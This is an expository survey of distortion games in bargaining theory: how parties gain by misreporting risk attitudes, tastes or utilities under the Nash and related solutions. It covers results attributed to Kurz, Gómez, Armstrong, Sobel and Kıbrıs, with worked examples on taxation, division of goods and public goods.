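With several goods, a linear report is a claim about tastes as well as risk. Someone who declares the utility $x_1 + x_2$ over two goods is claiming that a unit of one is always a perfect replacement for a unit of the other. If everyone knows this is false, nobody will accept the report. A party whose ordinal preferences are public can therefore report only utility functions that rank sure bundles in the known order.

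Kannai (1977), in *Concavifiability and constructions of concave utility functions*, supplied the counterpart of the linear report for this case. The party should declare the least concave representation of its preferences. A concave utility function $u$ is least concave if every other concave function that represents the same preferences equals $k(u)$ for some increasing, concave $k$. The underlying question of when a concave function can represent convex preferences goes back to Bruno de Finetti's work of 1949, according to Debreu's *Least concave utility functions* (first published in 1976).

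Suppose that a person ranks bundles of two goods by the product $x_1x_2$. The product is not concave, because doubling both goods quadruples it. Its square root is concave, and is the least concave representation of the ranking. Any other concave representation has the form $k(\sqrt{x_1x_2})$ with $k$ increasing. For bundles with equal amounts $t$ of both goods, this equals $k(t)$, so $k$ must be concave.

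A person with the utility $\sqrt{x_1x_2}$ is risk-neutral about some gambles and not others. A coin toss between nothing and one unit of each good is worth the same to them as half a unit of each for certain. A coin toss between one unit of only the first good and one unit of only the second is worthless, because either good is useless without the other. Kannai, Selden and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Neutrality Regions*, work out in general when someone with a non-linear concave utility is risk-neutral over a set of gambles in several goods. A party that declares its least concave utility is therefore claiming to be as close to risk-neutral as its known tastes allow.

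In Gómez's example, two parties with these tastes divide one unit of each good. The first has true utility $(x_1x_2)^{1/4}$ and the second $(x_1x_2)^{1/2}$. Every efficient division gives a party the same fraction of both goods, so the problem reduces to dividing a single good between parties whose utilities have exponents 1/2 and 1. If both report honestly, the first party gets a third of each good. If the first instead reports $(x_1x_2)^{1/2}$ and the second stays honest, each gets half.

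The equal split here comes from identical tastes. Suppose the first party cares more about good 1 and the second more about good 2, with least concave utilities $x_1^{2/3}x_2^{1/3}$ and $x_1^{1/3}x_2^{2/3}$. Suppose also that the first party's true utility is the square root of its least concave one, while the second party's true utility is its least concave one. If both are honest, the Nash solution gives the first party 1/2 of good 1 and 1/5 of good 2. If the first party hides its extra risk aversion, it gets 2/3 of good 1 and 1/3 of good 2, and the second party gets the rest. The lie removes the influence of risk attitudes, but tastes still determine who gets more of which good. This result requires tastes to be public, since, as Kıbrıs notes, there is no dominant report when parties can lie about them too.

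### Misreporting risk aversion to lower one's taxes

According to Gómez, the distortion game first appeared in work on taxation. In *Power and Taxes*, Kurz and Aumann (1977) had modelled a democracy in which citizens with different gross incomes and concave utilities for money set taxes by majority vote. As Osborne describes the model, any majority can confiscate everything the minority owns, but the minority can destroy its own endowment first, in effect by going on strike. Nobody carries out these threats in equilibrium, but they determine a compromise, which the model computes with the Harsanyi-Shapley-Nash value, an extension of the Nash solution to large groups whose members can form coalitions.

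When money is the only good, a citizen's tax in this compromise equals fear of ruin at the after-tax income, minus a credit that is the same for everybody. If $y$ is income before tax, $x$ income after tax and $c$ the credit, then

$$y - x = \frac{u(x)}{u'(x)} - c.$$

The taxes only redistribute income, so they add up to zero and $c$ is the average fear of ruin in the population. For a concave utility function, fear of ruin rises by at least one dollar with every extra dollar of after-tax income. The marginal tax rate in the model is therefore always at least 50%.

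The tax formula requires each citizen's utility function, and this is what citizens can misreport. Kurz (1977), in *Distortion of preferences, income distribution, and the case for a linear income tax*, examined the resulting game. In a large population, one person's report has a negligible effect on the credit. The person therefore wants to declare as little fear of ruin as possible, and among concave functions the linear one has the least, namely $x$ itself. If everyone declares it, the credit equals average income $m$, and the formula becomes

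$$y - x = \tfrac{1}{2}(y - m).$$

This is a linear income tax. Everyone pays half of any income above the average and receives half of any shortfall below it. Under honest reporting, two people with the same income could owe different amounts because one was more risk-averse, but after the misreporting the tax depends only on income.

The lies do not cancel out here, although they did when two equally risk-averse parties divided one unit. Suppose that average income is 40,000 dollars and that everyone really has square-root utility. Honest reports would produce a tax rate of two thirds, leaving someone who earns 100,000 dollars with 60,000 and someone who earns nothing with about 26,700. Both are tempted to claim to be risk-neutral, because if everyone else stayed honest, the lie would leave the high earner with 90,000 dollars or the person with no income with 40,000. If everyone lies, they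 end up with 70,000 and 20,000 dollars. Compared with honesty, universal lying lowers both the credit and the tax rate, and people with below-average incomes lose more from the smaller credit than they gain from the lower tax rate.

Kurz (1980), in *Income distribution and distortion of preferences*, extended the distortion game to an economy with several commodities. *Power and Taxes in a multi-commodity economy* had already done the same for the tax model, in which the government can collect taxes in goods or in money. The two methods are equivalent when the population is so large that no individual matters, but not when it is finite.

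### A rule that ignores what it asks for

Nash's rule was meant to weigh the parties' utilities against each other, but it stops doing so once the parties in the one-good game report strategically. An arbitrator could get the same result by ignoring the reports and splitting the unit in half. With several goods and known tastes, the arbitrator could compute the least concave utilities from those tastes, and again would learn nothing from the reports.

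One reply is that equal division of a single good is acceptable, because it wastes nothing and neither party would rather have the other's share. This reply should appeal to anyone who finds it odd that risk aversion reduces a party's share of something that involves no risk. On that view, the lies correct the rule's bias against the more risk-averse party, whereas Gómez describes their effect as a bias towards that party.

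That seems right as a defence of equal division, but it gives little support to the Nash solution. Parties can split equally without maximizing a product of utilities, and strategic parties would also reach an equal split under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Anyone who chose the Nash solution because it takes account of how the parties value different shares no longer has that reason to use it.

The loss of information also does more harm when the agreement is about risk. In the earlier insurance example, honest reports led to a premium of about 0.56. If the insured party claimed to be risk-neutral, the insurer would see no gain to share and no reason to sell. The insured party would do better to report just enough risk aversion to make a deal possible, and pay a premium just above the expected loss of 0.50. Crawford and Varian's result is about dividing a good when the division is certain,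 and declaring a linear utility is not good advice outside that setting.

### Why the reports have to be concave

A linear function is the best report because it has the highest elasticity the rules permit. Concavity keeps elasticity at or below 1, and a linear function has an elasticity of 1 everywhere. The best report changes with the limit, so if an arbitrator accepted only power utilities with exponents up to 0.8, both parties would declare 0.8.

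Equal division also depends on both parties facing the same limit. Suppose party 2 has a long record of buying expensive insurance, so nobody would believe it if it claimed an exponent above 1/2, while party 1 can credibly claim an exponent of 1. Each declares the highest exponent it can, and party 1 gets 2/3. If the true exponents are 1 for party 1 and 1/2 for party 2, this is the honest Nash solution. If both are 1/2, honest reports would have produced an equal split, and party 1 gains a sixth of the unit because it has no such record. Real negotiators often know something about each other, so the theorem's equal split may be less robust than it appears from the proof.

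The bound on elasticity also depends on everyone knowing that disagreement leaves both parties with nothing. A party that can misstate what disagreement is worth to it can exceed the bound. When the risk-neutral party in the earlier example claimed that disagreement was worth a fifth of the unit, the elasticity of its declared gain was $x/(x - 0.2)$, which is above 1. As a result it got 0.6, more than it could have got with any concave report about risk.

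Kıbrıs interprets the concavity requirement as an assumption that everyone knows the parties to be risk-averse. This is plausible for many people facing large stakes, but it fits poorly with the equilibrium, in which parties who are risk-averse to very different degrees all declare the same linear function. A listener learns nothing from that declaration, and an opponent who understood the game would ignore it. The result fits arbitration better than direct bargaining between two people, because an arbitrator who has promised to apply the Nash solution to whatever the parties declare does not have to believe them.

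An arbitrator can also enforce the restriction by refusing any report that is not concave. Gómez finds such limits acceptable when the arbitrator uses them to reach a desirable outcome despite the lies. When two parties bargain on their own, nobody is there to enforce a limit. Gómez sees no reason why someone willing to lie about risk aversion would then stop at risk neutrality, when claiming to enjoy risk might bring a larger share.

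## When any utility function may be reported

A linear report is the best one only because the arbitrator rejects convex utility functions, which describe someone who enjoys risk. In Gómez's version of the distortion game, each party may report any increasing utility function, including a convex one. Everyone still knows how the parties rank sure outcomes and that disagreement leaves both with nothing, so neither party can claim that a positive share is worse than no deal. A party who lies can get more than a linear report would bring, up to a limit set by the opponent's report. If parties can also claim that good deals are worse than no deal, even that limit gives the opponent little protection.

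### The midpoint guarantee

The limit comes from a property of the Nash solution. Each party has a highest reported gain among the agreements that both parties would accept, going by their reports. The Nash solution gives each party at least half of that gain.

To prove it, rescale the reported utilities so that disagreement is at (0, 0) and the Nash solution is at (1, 1). As in the derivation of the Nash solution, no feasible pair of utilities then sums to more than 2. Neither party's gain is negative at an agreement both would accept, so neither can gain more than 2. Each party gains 1 at the Nash solution, which is at least half of the most it could have gained.

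Gómez credits Sobel with discovering the importance of this midpoint guarantee for distortion games, and takes his own proof from Hervé Moulin. Moulin also showed in 1983 that the Nash solution is the only one that satisfies the guarantee together with other standard conditions.

Suppose an honest party with square-root utility is dividing one unit with a liar. The whole unit would give the honest party a utility of 1, so the guarantee secures it at least 1/2, the utility of a quarter of the unit. The liar can therefore get at most three quarters, whatever it reports. A lottery would not raise this limit, because a risk-averse party needs an average share above a quarter to reach the same expected utility.

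### A report that makes the frontier straight

Against this honest opponent, a linear report brings the liar 2/3 of the unit. The opponent keeps 1/3, which gives it a utility of 0.58, so the liar could still take a little more. Gómez shows how. If $u_2$ is the opponent's utility function, with the whole unit worth 1, the liar declares

$$\tilde u_1(x) = 1 - u_2(1 - x).$$

The two reported utilities now add up to 1 at every division, so the frontier of the feasible set is a straight line. If the opponent's utility is $w$, the Nash product is $w(1 - w)$, which is largest at $w = 1/2$, so the opponent gets exactly what the guarantee secures.

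If the honest opponent's utility is the square root function, the formula gives $1 - \sqrt{1 - x}$, a convex function that reaches 1/2 at $x = 3/4$. The liar gets three quarters of the unit and, by the guarantee, could not get more with any other report. The advantage over a linear report depends on how risk-averse the opponent is.

| Honest opponent's exponent | Share from a linear report | Share from the best report |
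|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 1/4 | 4/5 | 15/16 |

The method also works with several goods. For each bundle, the liar finds the highest utility the opponent could have while the liar stays as well off as with that bundle, and reports 1 minus this number. The report ranks bundles in the same order as the liar's true utility, so it is consistent with what everyone knows about the liar's tastes.

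Because the frontier is perfectly straight, a coin toss for the whole unit ties with the division into 3/4 and 1/4. Both give each party a reported utility of 1/2, so the Nash product is the same. In Gómez's game the parties get the sure division. A liar who doubts that the tie will be broken this way could instead declare $1 - (1 - x)^{0.55}$, which is slightly less convex. The Nash product then has a single peak, at a sure share of about 0.74.

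### Many equilibria

When both parties can report in this way, the game has many equilibria. Gómez shows that if the reported feasible set is convex, the reports form a Nash equilibrium exactly when each party's reported utility at the solution is 1/2 and its true utility is at least 1/2. Utilities are again scaled so that getting everything being bargained over is worth 1.

The first condition holds because if a party's reported utility were above 1/2, the other party could straighten the frontier and take the excess. Once both are at 1/2, the guarantee prevents either from taking more. The second condition holds because, under Gómez's rule, the parties toss a coin for everything if the reported feasible set is not convex. Either party can force the coin toss with an extreme enough report, so neither will settle for less than the toss is worth to it.

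An efficient division can therefore be an equilibrium outcome if and only if both parties like it at least as much as the coin toss. For two risk-neutral parties dividing one unit, only the equal split qualifies. For two parties with square-root utility, every division that gives each at least a quarter qualifies.

Gómez's two-good example has one party of each kind, because over equal fractions of both goods, the first party has square-root utility and the second is risk-neutral. In equilibrium, the first party can now get any fraction of both goods from 1/4 to 1/2. The first party is indifferent between the deal and the coin toss at 1/4, and the second party is indifferent at 1/2. The equal split that followed from concave reports is therefore the first party's best equilibrium outcome. Gómez concludes that without the concavity restriction, the outcome depends much more on the parties'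 bargaining abilities.

The honest division always lies within the range, because the guarantee also covers honest reports. But parties usually reach it through false reports. In the example, the first party can get the 1/3 share it would get under honest reporting by declaring a utility of $x^{0.63}$ for a fraction $x$ of both goods, if the second declares $1 - x^{0.63}$ for the remainder. Both utilities equal 1/2 when $x$ is 1/3. The first party then claims to be less risk-averse than it is, and the second claims to enjoy risk.

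Honesty can be an equilibrium if one party is risk-averse and the other is risk-loving to a matching degree. For example, if the true utilities are $\sqrt{x}$ and $1 - \sqrt{1 - x}$, the honest frontier is straight and neither party can gain by lying. *Self-optimality and efficiency in utility distortion games* (1992) calls preferences self-optimal if reporting them honestly is a Nash equilibrium, and applies the idea to bargaining.

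### The advantage of committing first

When any utility function may be reported, a party needs to know what the other will declare, because no report is best against every opponent. It did not need to know this when reports had to be concave. Suppose a party with square-root utility declares $1 - \sqrt{1 - x}$. If the opponent declares a square root, the party gets three quarters of the unit. If the opponent declares a linear function, the reported feasible set is not convex, so the two parties toss a coin for the whole unit, giving the party an expected utility of 0.5. A linear report would have given it half the unit for certain, with a utility of 0.71.

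A party that can commit to a report before the other chooses therefore has an advantage. Suppose both parties really have square-root utility, and party 1 irrevocably declares $1 - \sqrt{1 - x}$. Under the guarantee, any agreed division must give party 1 a reported utility of at least 1/2, which requires at least three quarters of the unit. Party 2 can accept the remaining quarter or force the coin toss, and it values the two equally. It can then do no better than report its true utility function. If party 1 had asked for slightly less than three quarters, party 2 would have strictly preferred the deal to the coin toss.

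The declaration works much like the bet made by Schelling's house buyer. It leaves the other side a single offer to take or refuse, provided the other side believes party 1 cannot revise it.

### When the claims are incompatible

If both of these parties declare the convex function, each claims that an equal split has a utility of only 0.29 and that it would rather toss a coin for the whole unit. The coin toss gives each a true expected utility of 0.5, whereas an equal split would have given each 0.71.

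These reports are nevertheless a Nash equilibrium. If only one party lowers its claim, it gets a quarter of the unit, which it values no more than the coin toss. Gómez describes such parties as too greedy in their claims to reach an agreement.

The Nash solution also prescribes the coin toss for two declared risk-lovers if the feasible set includes lotteries. Gómez uses it more widely, for every reported set of sure divisions that is not convex. Suppose a risk-neutral liar declares $x^2$ against an honest opponent with square-root utility. Gómez's rule leads to a coin toss, which gives the liar an expected share of 1/2. If the Nash solution could use lotteries over all divisions, it would give a 75% chance of a split of 8/9 to 1/9 in the liar's favour and a 25% chance that the opponent takes everything, so the liar's expected share would be 2/3. Under either rule, the liar does no better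 than the 2/3 a linear report would have brought, and worse than the 3/4 it could have had.

The range of equilibria depends on the coin toss. If incompatible reports led to no deal, Gómez's second condition would exclude nothing, because any division is at least as good as nothing. A split of 99 to 1 could then be an equilibrium.

### Calling a good deal worse than no deal

In Gómez's game, a party can exaggerate its taste for risk but can't claim that a share of the good is worse than nothing, although parties can make such claims in many negotiations. Schelling's buyer makes one when he says he will pay no more than 16,000 dollars for the house, since this amounts to claiming that he would prefer no sale to any higher price.

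Stuart Armstrong analysed such lies in two posts on the online forum LessWrong. *In the Pareto world, liars prosper* (Armstrong, 2011) argued that lying sometimes pays under any symmetric rule with Pareto-optimal outcomes. *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) found that, under the Nash solution, a party that knows the other's preferences can force the rule to select any outcome without a lottery that both parties truly prefer to disagreement, including the one it likes best. It does this by lowering its reported utility for every other outcome until those outcomes seem worse to it than disagreement.

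Suppose two parties choose among three outcomes, and disagreement is worth 0 to each.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's true utility | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Honest party's utility | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If both are honest, the Nash solution is an even lottery between A and C, which is worth 0.55 to each and so beats B for both. Now suppose the liar keeps its report of 1 for C but claims that A and B are worth -8. In a lottery with probability $q$ of A and otherwise C, the product of the reported gains is

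$$(1 - 9q)(0.1 + 0.9q).$$

This falls as soon as $q$ rises above zero, so the rule selects C with certainty. The liar gets 1 and the honest party gets 0.1. Any report below -8 has the same effect.

The liar has to claim a number this low because the Nash solution can select lotteries. If the liar had claimed only -1 for A and B, the solution would still have included a 19% chance of A. Armstrong mentions this complication and adds that a liar has to take further precautions under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which also uses each party's best possible outcome. He considers that rule's failure the worst, because it maximises nothing, for the sake of fairness, and the liar can still choose the outcome.

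Fixing the disagreement point from outside does not prevent the lie, because the liar can admit that disagreement is worth 0 and misreport only the value of the deals. Armstrong's later post *Lying in negotiations* extends the argument to any rule that uses only the disagreement point and the utilities. An informed liar facing an honest party can obtain any outcome the honest party would have reached with some other possible partner by claiming that partner's utility function.

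### Why the guarantee does not prevent this

The midpoint guarantee still holds in Armstrong's case. It secures half of the best outcome that both parties claim to accept, but the liar has made that outcome much worse for the honest party. The table shows what happens as the liar lowers its reports for A and B.

| Liar's report for A and B | Honest party's best utility in a lottery both claim to accept | Honest party gets | Liar really gets |
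|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| -1 | 0.55 | 0.275 | 0.825 |
| -8 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 |

When the liar reports 0, it still claims to accept A, but only just, so the honest party gets half the utility A would give it. When the liar reports -1, it claims to reject any lottery with more than a 50% chance of A. The honest party's best acceptable lottery is then worth 0.55, and it gets half of that. When the liar reports -8, it claims to reject any lottery with more than a one in nine chance of A. In all three rows with a lie, the honest party gets exactly half the utility of its best lottery among those the liar claims to accept.

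This explains why Gómez's liar has to leave the honest party half of its best possible utility, while Armstrong's can leave it almost nothing. In Gómez's game, both parties accept every division, so a false report can't rule any out. When two risk-neutral parties divide one unit, a liar within Gómez's limits gets at most half against an honest opponent. If the liar can claim that any share below 0.98 is worse than no deal, it gets 0.99. The opponent gets 0.01, which is still half of the 0.02 the liar claims to be willing to give up.

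Ignoring the other deals is reasonable when the reports are honest. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* describes a principle under which a solution depends only on options that give each party at least its disagreement utility, since voluntary bargaining could not lead to the others. But if an arbitrator applies this principle to reported utilities, a party can remove any deal it dislikes by reporting that the deal is worse for it than disagreement.

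### When both parties lie

If one party lies in this way, the outcome can still be efficient, as C is in the example, where the lie only moves utility from one party to the other. *On the Actual Inefficiency of Efficient Negotiation Methods* (Barzanti and Mastroleo, 2012) shows more generally that the Nash solution allows manipulation that leaves the outcome efficient.

The waste comes when both parties lie. If the second party also claims that everything except its favourite, A, is worth -8, no outcome or lottery is acceptable to both. They make no deal and get 0 each, although even B would have given them 0.5. Armstrong notes that this is the standard result when both parties lie in this way, unless a single outcome is better than all the others for both.

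With these numbers, the choice between lying and honesty is closer to a game of chicken than to a prisoner's dilemma. One reader asked in the comments on the 2013 post whether it is like a prisoner's dilemma, and another agreed that it is. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by lying whatever the other does. Here, a party that expects the other to lie gets 0.1 if it is honest and nothing if it tells the same extreme lie. Each party therefore wants to commit first, as in Gómez's game.

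A party facing a liar can also respond with a more moderate lie. Suppose the first liar has claimed -8 for A and B, and the second party now claims that C is worth -0.12 to it instead of the true 0.1. The first liar's report still allows up to a one-in-nine chance of A, and the rule now selects a lottery that gives A almost that chance. The second party's true utility nearly doubles, to about 0.2. The first liar could have prevented this by claiming a number far below -8. Armstrong wondered whether several rounds of lying would settle into an equilibrium, but left the question open.

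### What the liar has to know

A convex report, unlike a linear one, requires knowledge of the opponent. Suppose a risk-neutral liar believes that the opponent's exponent is 1/2 and declares $1 - \sqrt{1 - x}$. If the exponent is really 1/4, the liar gets 0.89 of the unit, less than the best possible 0.94 but more than the 0.80 from a linear report. If the exponent is really 0.8, the reported set is not convex and the liar faces a coin toss with an expected share of 0.50, less than the 0.56 from a linear report. Overestimating the opponent's risk aversion is therefore more dangerous than underestimating it.

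Armstrong's liar can lose the deal. If C were worth -0.2 to the honest party, a liar who falsely rejected A and B would leave no outcome that both could accept, whereas the liar would have got about 0.45 by being honest. The liar also has to know which outcomes are available in order to reject all but one.

A commenter on the 2013 post proposed always reporting anything worse than disagreement as infinitely bad, a lie that would need no such knowledge. This protects a party from lotteries that might leave it worse off, but it can also rule out a good deal. Suppose one option gives you 1 and the other party -0.2, and a second option does the reverse. A coin toss between them is worth 0.4 to each of you, and you would lose it by calling the second option infinitely bad.

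Another reader questioned where the liar's knowledge would come from. The reader argued that if the parties know each other's preferences, they can ignore each other's claims, and if they have only those claims to go on, the claims convey no information, because anyone can claim anything. Armstrong replied that the worrying case is when one party knows much more about the other than vice versa. Barzanti and Mastroleo suggest how this might arise in electronic negotiation. They cite a method that learns the parties' preferences during the talks to find efficient settlements, and warn that one party could use the same technique to exploit the other.

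### What makes such reports hard to believe

An opponent can test some of these claims. Someone who declares $1 - \sqrt{1 - x}$ claims to be indifferent between three quarters of the unit for certain and a coin toss for all of it. An opponent with square-root utility loses nothing by offering the coin toss instead of the three quarters, and a risk-neutral liar would then expect only half the unit. If the liar in Armstrong's example says that A is worth -8, the opponent can make A its final offer, which the liar secretly prefers to getting nothing. This test works only if the liar believes that the offer is final, so the opponent needs a commitment of its own.

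The honest party can also refuse to go along with the rule. One reader of the 2013 post argued that a party has no power over which deal the two sides reach unless it is willing to turn down some deals that would leave it better off than no deal. In the example, the honest party would have to refuse C and give up 0.1. This makes the lie riskier, but the refusal looks exactly like the liar's behaviour, so an outsider could not easily tell which party was trying to exploit the other.

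Armstrong suggests inspecting the other party's history, or even its code, to discover what it really values, and refusing to trade with anyone who makes this difficult. A party can also hide its own preferences. Or it can bargain with many partners at once, so that a liar would need one false report that worked against all of them. In repeated dealings, a party caught lying risks its reputation. Armstrong does not calculate how much any of these measures would reduce the gain from lying.

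Extreme claims are also less attractive if they might end the talks. In the model in Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), that risk leads two similar sides to an equal split. Rasmusen's bargainers choose how tough to be instead of reporting utilities to an arbitrator, so the result does not carry over directly to the distortion game. The difference matters because Armstrong's liar knows exactly what the honest party will accept and can therefore demand almost everything without risking the deal.

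## Misreporting tastes when several goods are divided

In Sobel's version of the distortion game, two parties divide several goods and can lie about their tastes as well as their attitudes to risk. No report is dominant, because a party's best lie depends on what the other declares. But Sobel found that two lies can each be the best response to the other and lead to the division a market would produce if both parties started with equal budgets.

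### A lie about tastes

Suppose two parties divide a tonne of wheat and a tonne of rice, and both get nothing if they disagree. Party 1's utility is 0.8 times its share of the wheat plus 0.2 times its share of the rice. Party 2's weights are 0.2 for wheat and 0.8 for rice. If both report their tastes honestly, the Nash solution gives party 1 all the wheat and party 2 all the rice, and each has a utility of 0.8.

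Now suppose party 1 claims to have almost the same tastes as party 2, say 0.21 for wheat and 0.79 for rice. It still appears to care slightly more about wheat than party 2 does, so an efficient division still gives it the wheat first. But because it now claims to value the wheat so little, the rule also gives it some of the rice. As party 1's report gets closer to party 2's, its bundle approaches all the wheat and 3/8 of the rice. In the limit, each party's utility is 0.5 according to the reports. Party 1's true utility is 0.8 + 0.2 × 3/8 = 0.875, and party 2's has fallen to 0.5.

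The lie must be precise. If party 1 goes slightly too far and reports 0.19 for wheat and 0.81 for rice, it appears to care more about rice than party 2 does. The rule then gives party 1 5/8 of the rice and no wheat, which is worth only 0.125 to it.

Party 2 can misreport in the same way by claiming 0.79 for wheat and 0.21 for rice. The table gives the true utilities of party 1 and party 2, in that order.

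| | Party 2 is honest | Party 2 imitates party 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Party 1 is honest | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.51, 0.87 |
| Party 1 imitates party 2 | 0.87, 0.51 | 0.20, 0.20 |

If both parties imitate each other, each gets the good it cares about least. Each therefore wants to lie only if it expects the other to be honest.

A party can find a promising lie without knowing what the other will report. In *(Any selection of) the egalitarian Walrasian rule is subject to obvious manipulations*, Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2025) studied parties who report linear utilities to a rule that maximises the Nash product. In their example, one party values two goods at 0.45 and 0.55. If it is honest, its utility is between 0.50 and 0.55, whatever the other party reports. If it claims to value the first good at 0.9, its utility can be as low as 0.45 or as high as 0.75. The highest utility occurs when the other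 party claims to value the first good even more.

Bardier and colleagues prove that any party that values all the goods can tell a lie of this kind by exaggerating the value of the good it likes least. In the best case, the party gets more than it ever could by being honest. No lie can improve its worst case, however, because an honest party is already guaranteed an equal share of the total value. A cautious party that knows nothing about its opponent therefore has a good reason to be honest.

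### Sobel's theorem

Sobel's theorem compares the bargain with an imaginary market in which the prices of one unit of each good add up to 1 and each party has a budget of 1/2. Each party buys the bundle it likes best among those it can afford. If the purchases add up to exactly the amounts available, the result is an equal-income competitive allocation. Neither party prefers the other's bundle, since it could have bought that bundle itself. The theorem uses the constrained version, in which a party also can't ask for more of a good than exists.

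The theorem covers two parties who have concave, increasing utility functions and divide any number of goods. It applies to a class of bargaining rules, including Nash's and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Kıbrıs lists the class's defining properties as Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and the midpoint guarantee. Under any such rule, every constrained equal-income competitive allocation for the parties' true utilities is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium of the distortion game. In these equilibria both parties report the same linear utility function, with the market prices as its coefficients. Sobel also proved that, conversely, if both parties report linear utilities in equilibrium, the outcome must be one of these allocations.

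The proof turns each party into a shopper. Suppose party 2 reports a value of $q$ for the wheat and $1 - q$ for the rice. By this report, everything together is worth 1, so the midpoint guarantee secures party 2 a bundle worth at least 1/2. If party 1 gets a share $x$ of the wheat and $y$ of the rice, then

$$qx + (1-q)y \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

This is a budget constraint, with party 2's reported values as the prices. Party 1 can't get a bundle beyond it with any report. If party 1 reports the same values as party 2, every division that splits the reported value equally has the same Nash product, so party 1 can get any bundle on the budget line if the tie is broken in its favour. In the opening example, party 2 reported honestly, so the prices were 0.2 for the wheat and 0.8 for the rice. Party 1 in effect bought all the wheat for 0.2 and spent its other 0.3 on 3/8 of the rice.

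Suppose both parties report 0.5 for each good. Party 1 spends its whole budget on wheat and party 2 spends its whole budget on rice. Neither can afford anything it would like better, so these reports are an equilibrium. Each party gets a utility of 0.8, the same as if both were honest.

Two linear reports with different relative values can't be an equilibrium. If the parties appear to have different tastes, an efficient division gives at least one of them more than half of its reported total. The other party's bundle is then worth less than half of the total at the first party's reported values. By copying those values, the other party could get a bundle that is worth half at those values and that it likes better.

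### When the lies change the division

Honest reports and this equilibrium gave the same division of the wheat and rice because the parties' true utilities were linear. Bardier and colleagues credit the explanation to Eisenberg and Gale, who showed in 1959 that maximising the product of linear utilities selects the equal-income competitive allocations. The same holds for any concave utility function that doubles when the amount of every good doubles.

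The result changes if one party's utility grows more slowly than this. The two parties in the earlier example had public tastes, but here they can lie about them. Party 1's true utility from amounts $x$ and $y$ of two goods is $(x^{2/3}y^{1/3})^{1/2}$, and party 2's is $x^{1/3}y^{2/3}$. As before, the square root makes party 1 more risk-averse, so honest bargaining gives it only 1/2 of the first good and 1/5 of the second.

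In the equilibrium with linear reports, both parties claim to value the two goods equally, so each good has a price of 1/2. Given its tastes, party 1 spends two thirds of its budget on the first good and one third on the second, which gets it 2/3 of the first good and 1/3 of the second. The square root no longer matters, because it changes risk aversion but not the ranking of bundles, and what a party buys depends only on that ranking. Party 1 gains from the lies and party 2 loses.

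Party 1 also got 2/3 of the first good and 1/3 of the second when everyone knew the parties' tastes and each declared its least concave utility. But those reports are no longer an equilibrium if parties can lie about tastes. If party 2 declares $x^{1/3}y^{2/3}$, party 1 can pretend to like the second good more than it does by reporting a linear utility with weights of 0.44 on the first good and 0.56 on the second. It then gets about 0.62 of the first good and 0.40 of the second, which it prefers to 2/3 and 1/3.

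Party 1 behaves like a monopolist here. Party 2's willingness to exchange one good for the other depends on how much of each it has, so party 1 can influence the terms of the exchange through its report. If party 2 had reported a linear utility, those terms would have been fixed and party 1 could only have chosen what to buy.

### More parties and public goods

With three or more parties, one party's options depend on all the others' reports, which may not be consistent with a single set of prices. In *The Manipulability of Resource Allocation Mechanisms*, Thomson (1984) studied manipulation by many parties under a wide range of rules. According to Kıbrıs, he made the problem manageable by assuming quasilinear preferences, under which the amount of money a party would give up for the other goods does not depend on how much money it has. He found that all rules satisfying a monotonicity condition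 become essentially equivalent to the competitive market once the parties manipulate them. For most of the other rules he considered, the equilibrium reports make the parties' initial holdings appear efficient, as if the parties had nothing to gain from trade.

Kıbrıs instead assumed interiority, which means that a party prefers any bundle with some of every good to any bundle that lacks one of them. The utility function $x^{1/3}y^{2/3}$ satisfies this assumption because it is zero when either good is missing. The linear utilities for wheat and rice violate it, as do quasilinear preferences, so Kıbrıs's results and Thomson's cover separate cases.

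In Kıbrıs's model, each party starts with some of every good and keeps its original bundle if they disagree. Suppose all the parties report linear utilities, but two report different relative values for the goods. A division that is efficient according to the reports then leaves one of these two with none of some good. By interiority, that party prefers its original bundle, which contains some of every good, and an honest report would have given it a bundle at least as good as the original. In an equilibrium with linear reports, all the parties must therefore report the same relative values. The outcome is a competitive allocation in which each party's budget is the value of its original bundle.

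This result holds for every bargaining rule that, judged by the parties' reports, is Pareto-optimal and leaves nobody worse off than disagreement would. It holds even for a rule that always gives one party all the reported gains. The parties all report the same relative values for the goods, so the initial holdings already look efficient and there are no reported gains to divide. The parties still make the trades they truly want, because these trades leave nobody worse off according to the reports.

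Kıbrıs also applied the analysis to a public good, which everyone enjoys in full once somebody has paid for it. The counterpart of the competitive allocation is the Lindahl allocation, in which each party pays its own price per unit and, at these prices, all parties want the same amount of the good.

Suppose two neighbours each have 0.5 units of money and can build a park at a cost of 1 per unit of land. Their tastes lead the first to spend 60% of its money on the park at any price, and the second to spend 20%. The Lindahl allocation is a park of 0.4 units, for which the first pays 0.3 and the second pays 0.1, or 0.75 and 0.25 per unit. In the matching equilibrium of the distortion game, each neighbour reports its own price as the value of a unit of park. The second can't avoid paying by reporting a lower value, because the first claims that it would refuse to pay more than 0.75 per unit,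 and so no park would be built.

Every constrained Lindahl allocation is an equilibrium outcome of this kind. The converse requires interiority, even with two parties. In Kıbrıs's counterexample, each party has 0.5 units of a private good and can turn some of it into the public good. If $x$ is a party's amount of the private good and $y$ is the amount of the public good, party 1's true utility is $x^{1/5}y^{4/5}$ and party 2's is $x + 2y$, which violates interiority. If party 1 declares that a unit of the public good is worth more than 2/7 to it, the rule picks the best deal for party 1 that party 2 would accept. Otherwise, the rule picks the best deal for party 2 that party 1 would accept.

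In one equilibrium, party 1 declares a linear value of exactly 2/7. The parties produce 0.7 units of the public good, and party 2 contributes all of its 0.5 units. Both would be better off if party 1 contributed enough to produce another 0.1 units. But if party 1 declares a higher linear value, the rule switches to an outcome that leaves it with either less of the public good or none of the private good.

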